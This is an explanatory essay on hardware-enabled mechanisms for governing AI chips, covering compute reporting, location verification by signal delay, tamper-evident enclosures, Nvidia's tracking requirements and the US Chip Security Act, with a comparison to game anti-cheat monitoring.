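Most people who use AI don't own the computers that do most of the computing. A government could therefore monitor the specialised chips that train and run the largest models instead of monitoring private devices. These chips are expensive, sit mostly in data centres and come from a few companies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that these chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

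The proposals rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in an AI chip or its firmware that report on or limit the chip's use. Some would help enforce US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Others would support future laws or treaties on dangerous AI development, but none of the proposals would let an examiner detect whether a student had used a chatbot.

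### What the mechanisms would do

Location verification would show roughly where a chip is. Usage reports would show how much computation a developer used to train a model, which regulators treat as a rough measure of its capability. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that regulators depend on the companies' own figures. The calculation is

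**training computation = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds**

A developer with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days if training used 40% of that capacity. The developer could understate the number of chips, their speed, the share of capacity used or the training time, so some researchers want each chip to count its own operations and sign the total. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them through the firmware.

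Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Software has identified AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested this software against developers who disguise their work.

A stricter proposal is to have the chip itself check a signed licence and stop working when the licence runs out. One design that Ansari describes spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. At under 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors, so space is not the obstacle. Ansari rates on-chip metering as still needing research and development, partly because no working prototype exists.

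Regulators could also limit large training runs by restricting how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Each chip would accept encrypted connections only from others in its approved group. In one example, a group of 1,000 chips would take 289 days to do the work that 10,000 chips do in 29 days. Small projects could continue as before. Developers might get around the limit by training one model across several groups with slower connections between them. Ansari counts this among the main threats to such rules.

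### Location from signal delay

GPS doesn't suit data centres, because its signals often can't get through the walls and an owner can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The main alternative measures how long a chip takes to reply:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
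3. The landmark verifies the signature and records the time that has passed.

The first two steps resemble remote attestation. The third gives a limit on distance, because a reply can't travel faster than light:

**maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed**

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 100 km to the calculated limit.

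A smuggler can add delay but not remove it, and added delay only makes a chip seem farther away. It can't make a chip in China look as if it were near Singapore. Hainan, an island in southern China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply over fibre from there would take nearly 20 milliseconds. A reply to a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out China. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip could be in China or the network could be busy.

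The figure of 200 km per millisecond is for signals in optical fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a fast enough radio link could in principle send signals faster than fibre allows. A cautious regulator would allow for 1,500 km instead of 1,000, which still excludes Hainan.

Verifying a chip's location is harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to show that a chip is outside China. CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Using several landmarks narrows the location, because the chip must lie where the circles around them all overlap.

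Estimates of the cost of verifying chips' locations differ widely. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The lower figure is plausible only if the system uses existing servers, as a demonstration with H100 chips did. Both figures are small compared with the $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips smuggled into China in three months, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer.

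### Keeping the credentials with the chip

The delay shows how far away the private key is, but the chip could be somewhere else. Suppose a smuggler leaves a device in Malaysia that forwards each request to a chip in China. The round trip to China adds delay, which reveals that the key is not in Malaysia. But if the smuggler could copy the key into the device, it could answer immediately while the chip worked in China. The design therefore has to keep the key inside the chip and prevent anyone from separating the part that answers from the part that computes.

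Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but a regulator would need it to work on many thousands of chips, even as the chips age and people try to imitate them.

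Smugglers can also disconnect a chip so that it doesn't reply, but a chip may fail to reply because it is broken or because its data centre is kept offline for security. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report, therefore recommends combining signal-delay checks with physical inspections. It expects the checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that supporters have paid too little attention to their shortcomings. Like a proctoring flag, a missed reply justifies investigation but not a penalty.

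Someone also has to know where each chip should be, even after several resales. CSET proposes giving that job to a single body and having an independent operator run the landmarks.

Location checks can't detect a Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia over the internet, because the chip never moves. The US government addressed this separately in November 2026. Overseas data centres now need a licence to supply companies based in China with more than a set amount of advanced computing, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026).

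Nvidia has itself begun to use location checks on neoclouds, which buy its chips and rent them out. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds outside the United States must run its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the system uses reply times and data from the servers, and covers more than 100,000 chips. One leading developer uses roughly that many to train a model. The neoclouds control the servers that run the software, so the man-at-the-end problem applies here too. Nvidia also plans on-site checks, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

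### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Developers could still use chips in an approved data centre to train a forbidden model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a device that would let them prove they had followed a rule without revealing their model or data. The device has two main parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure.

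The guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors the AI chip. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above a certain number of operations. The processor would count the operations on its chip and exchange encrypted messages with the processors on other chips, so a developer couldn't hide a large run by dividing it among thousands of chips. The processor would then sign a statement that the run had stayed within the limit.

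In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can cut the chip off if the developer breaks the rule. The component that connects a chip to the network is already in the right place to do this, so another company might be able to replace it with a modified one. Ansari warns that a single processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

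Updates could change the rules, but only if parties chosen in advance, such as several governments, approved. The design would be open so that each government could check it for hidden ways to spy on or control the chips.

The secure enclosure protects the hardware from its owner. A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one permanently disables the chip before an attacker can extract the keys. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough to verify what a developer has already done. A promise about future conduct requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, because a developer who no longer minded getting caught could otherwise remove the guarantee processor and continue without it.

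Much of this has not been built yet. Petrie and Aarne list four development projects: the enclosure, a guarantee processor that rivals could trust, an accurate record of the computations in a training run, and software that checks the record against the rules. Engineers would then have to fit the results into real data centres.

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready by 2027. They estimated that chip makers would need one to four years to add it to their leading designs, and that older chips would stay useful for the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the protected chips would replace older ones for those models between about August 2030 and late 2034. Adding a device to existing chips or changing their firmware would be faster, but an attacker could detach an added device more easily, and new firmware is only as secure as the chip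 it runs on.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to check what a developer has declared about its computing work without trusting the chips. Equipment in the data centre would copy network traffic, and other computers would repeat some of the work. Rival governments might find this easier to accept than a shared chip design, though it would require physical monitoring of the site.

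### The Chip Security Act

The main US bill on chip tracking is much less ambitious. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version a week later. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department one year after enactment, instead of the original 180 days, to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The mechanism would have to make it possible, as far as practicable, to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

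The Chip Security Act doesn't require signal-delay checks. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists regular on-site audits, certification by a US-based company that controls the chips, signal-delay checks, or another mechanism the department approves. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that one of these would be enough under the committee's version. Transformer notes that the bill doesn't require a "kill switch" to disable chips remotely.

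Reports of the committee's vote conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote, but the congressional record reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* gives a recorded vote of 42 to 0. Govly's summary of the meeting says the committee postponed its recorded votes, which may explain the difference.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act include people who disagree about much else in AI policy. In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, argues that exporters need confidence that their chips won't reach the Chinese military. Dorsey (2026) supports the bill in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns on AI safety, argues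 that the bill's checks would reveal only a chip's approximate region, not the models or data on it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the House bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. Nvidia's own tracking requirement has since made the feasibility objection much harder to defend.

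Nvidia also objects that tracking could make foreign customers trust it less and switch to a Chinese supplier such as Huawei. In 2025 it said that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and argued against adding either. The bill requires neither, but a foreign buyer could reasonably worry that a later law would. Critics of Apple's photo scanning similarly worried about what the company might search for next.

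In December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. Its supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill by October. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the act along with two other chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the package within days. Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, though its final wording may differ from the committee's version.

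### Chips, gaming PCs and exam laptops

The table compares AI chips with the devices that anti-cheat and proctoring software monitor. The last column shows how the anti-cheat record affects the case for monitoring chips.

| Point | Gaming PCs and exam laptops | AI chips | Case for monitoring chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of devices | Tens of millions | Far fewer, often thousands in one building | Stronger |
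| Number of owners | Nearly as many as devices | A few leading developers, plus smaller buyers and resellers | Stronger for developers, weaker for resellers |
| Adversary's budget | Usually no more than a few thousand dollars | Up to that of a state | Weaker |
| Physical possession | Player or student | Data-centre operator or smuggler | Weaker, though less so than for PCs |
| Inspection | Impractical, apart from a look through a webcam | Possible at known sites | Stronger |
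| Smuggled chips | A phone serves the same purpose | Already common | Weaker |
| Rival chips | Another laptop serves the same purpose | Less capable so far | Weaker, by a little for now |
| More efficient algorithms | AI models small enough for a laptop | The same result from fewer chips | Weaker over time |
| Cost of a false alarm | A lost account or a disputed exam | An inspection, or an expensive chip disabled | Stronger for reports, weaker for automatic shutdown |

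Monitoring AI chips is much easier because there are few devices and owners. A regulator could talk to every leading AI developer, whereas a game company can't visit millions of players. Resellers are more like cheaters who open new accounts. Transformer describes smugglers who import chips legally through a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and send them to China, after which the shell company disappears.

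Chip owners have the same basic advantage as PC owners because they physically possess the hardware. But the closest comparison is a games console, since one company, Nvidia, designs both the chip and its firmware. Consoles have almost no memory-copying cheats, which is encouraging, but console hackers have never stood to gain as much as chip smugglers do.

Money matters in another way too. Copying a finished cheat costs almost nothing, but a smuggler who has to extract a separate key from every chip faces a cost each time:

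**cost per chip = cost of developing the attack ÷ number of chips + cost of attacking each one**

Suppose the attack costs $10 million to develop and $2,000 to carry out on each chip. A smuggler with 100 chips would pay $102,000 per chip, which is far too much, but one with 10,000 chips would pay only $3,000. Erich Grunewald of IAPS, quoted in Transformer, says single shipments of 10,000 chips do occur. The protection would stop small smugglers better than large ones. If the attacker found a flaw in software that all the chips share, the cost per chip could fall almost to zero, as it does for game cheats.

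People can evade chip monitoring by using unmonitored chips, just as exam candidates can evade monitoring by using a phone. Smuggled chips that predate the requirement may never respond to a landmark server, and China's own chips won't either. In 2025 Chinese chips were still far behind American ones in quality and scale, but China was trying hard to catch up. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the leading manufacturer.

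Better algorithms could weaken even a perfectly enforced limit. If they halved the computation needed for a given model every year, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take an eighth as many after three years. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit. Each reduction would bring in more companies, which would shrink the advantage of having few owners to monitor.

False alarms are tolerable if they only lead to a visit. Suppose 0.1% of chips trigger one each year. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 100 false alarms a year, or two a week, which technicians could investigate. If each alarm permanently disabled a chip worth $30,000, the owner would lose $3 million worth of chips a year, and some training runs might be interrupted. The firmware failures and mistaken bans in games are good reasons to expect false alarms.

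### Testing the case for tamper evidence

Ansari argues that mechanisms for monitoring chips shouldn't have to be tamper-proof. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses seals that are hard for a government to break without leaving evidence. Chips could meet the same standard if inspectors regularly checked their enclosures. If the mechanisms did have to be tamper-proof, the anti-cheat record would count heavily against every proposal for chips, because even the best-defended games had cheats on sale, and chip smugglers can have far more money than players.

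Sampling makes this practical. If a share p of the chips show signs of tampering that an inspector would recognise, and the inspector examines n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a developer has tampered with 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, an inspector who examines 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. If the inspector recognises tampering only half the time, the chance falls to 78%, and examining 600 chips brings it back to 95%. A developer who tampered with only ten chips would probably escape detection, but ten chips are of little use for training a leading model. This is an advantage over monitoring games, where one undetected cheater can spoil a match.

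The calculation assumes that the inspector can choose any chip and arrives with little warning. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act refers only to "periodic" audits, which would give an owner time to move the evidence. Inspections also need to be frequent. In the earlier example, a developer needed 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, so an annual inspection might find the broken seals months after the model was finished.

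Staffing could also be a problem. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process licences and prepare reports as well as look for violators. Ten people could follow up some leads, but they couldn't routinely inspect data centres around the world. Companies or independent auditors would have to do most of the inspections, and someone would have to check their work.

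Tamper evidence also does little against an owner willing to break the rules openly. In December 2002 North Korea removed the IAEA's seals from its nuclear facilities and expelled the inspectors. The violation was public, but the country still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A government that decided to leave an AI treaty could do the same with its chips. Disabling the chips automatically might stop it, but that requires the tamper-responsive enclosure, which is harder to build and makes false alarms much more damaging.

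Tamper evidence is therefore a fair standard for companies like Nvidia's largest American customers, which have known addresses and a lot to lose if an inspector finds a broken seal. It works poorly against smuggling, because an inspector can't examine a chip that has disappeared. In that case the useful evidence is that the chip is missing, so the regulator needs an accurate register of chips and a penalty for whoever last had the missing one.
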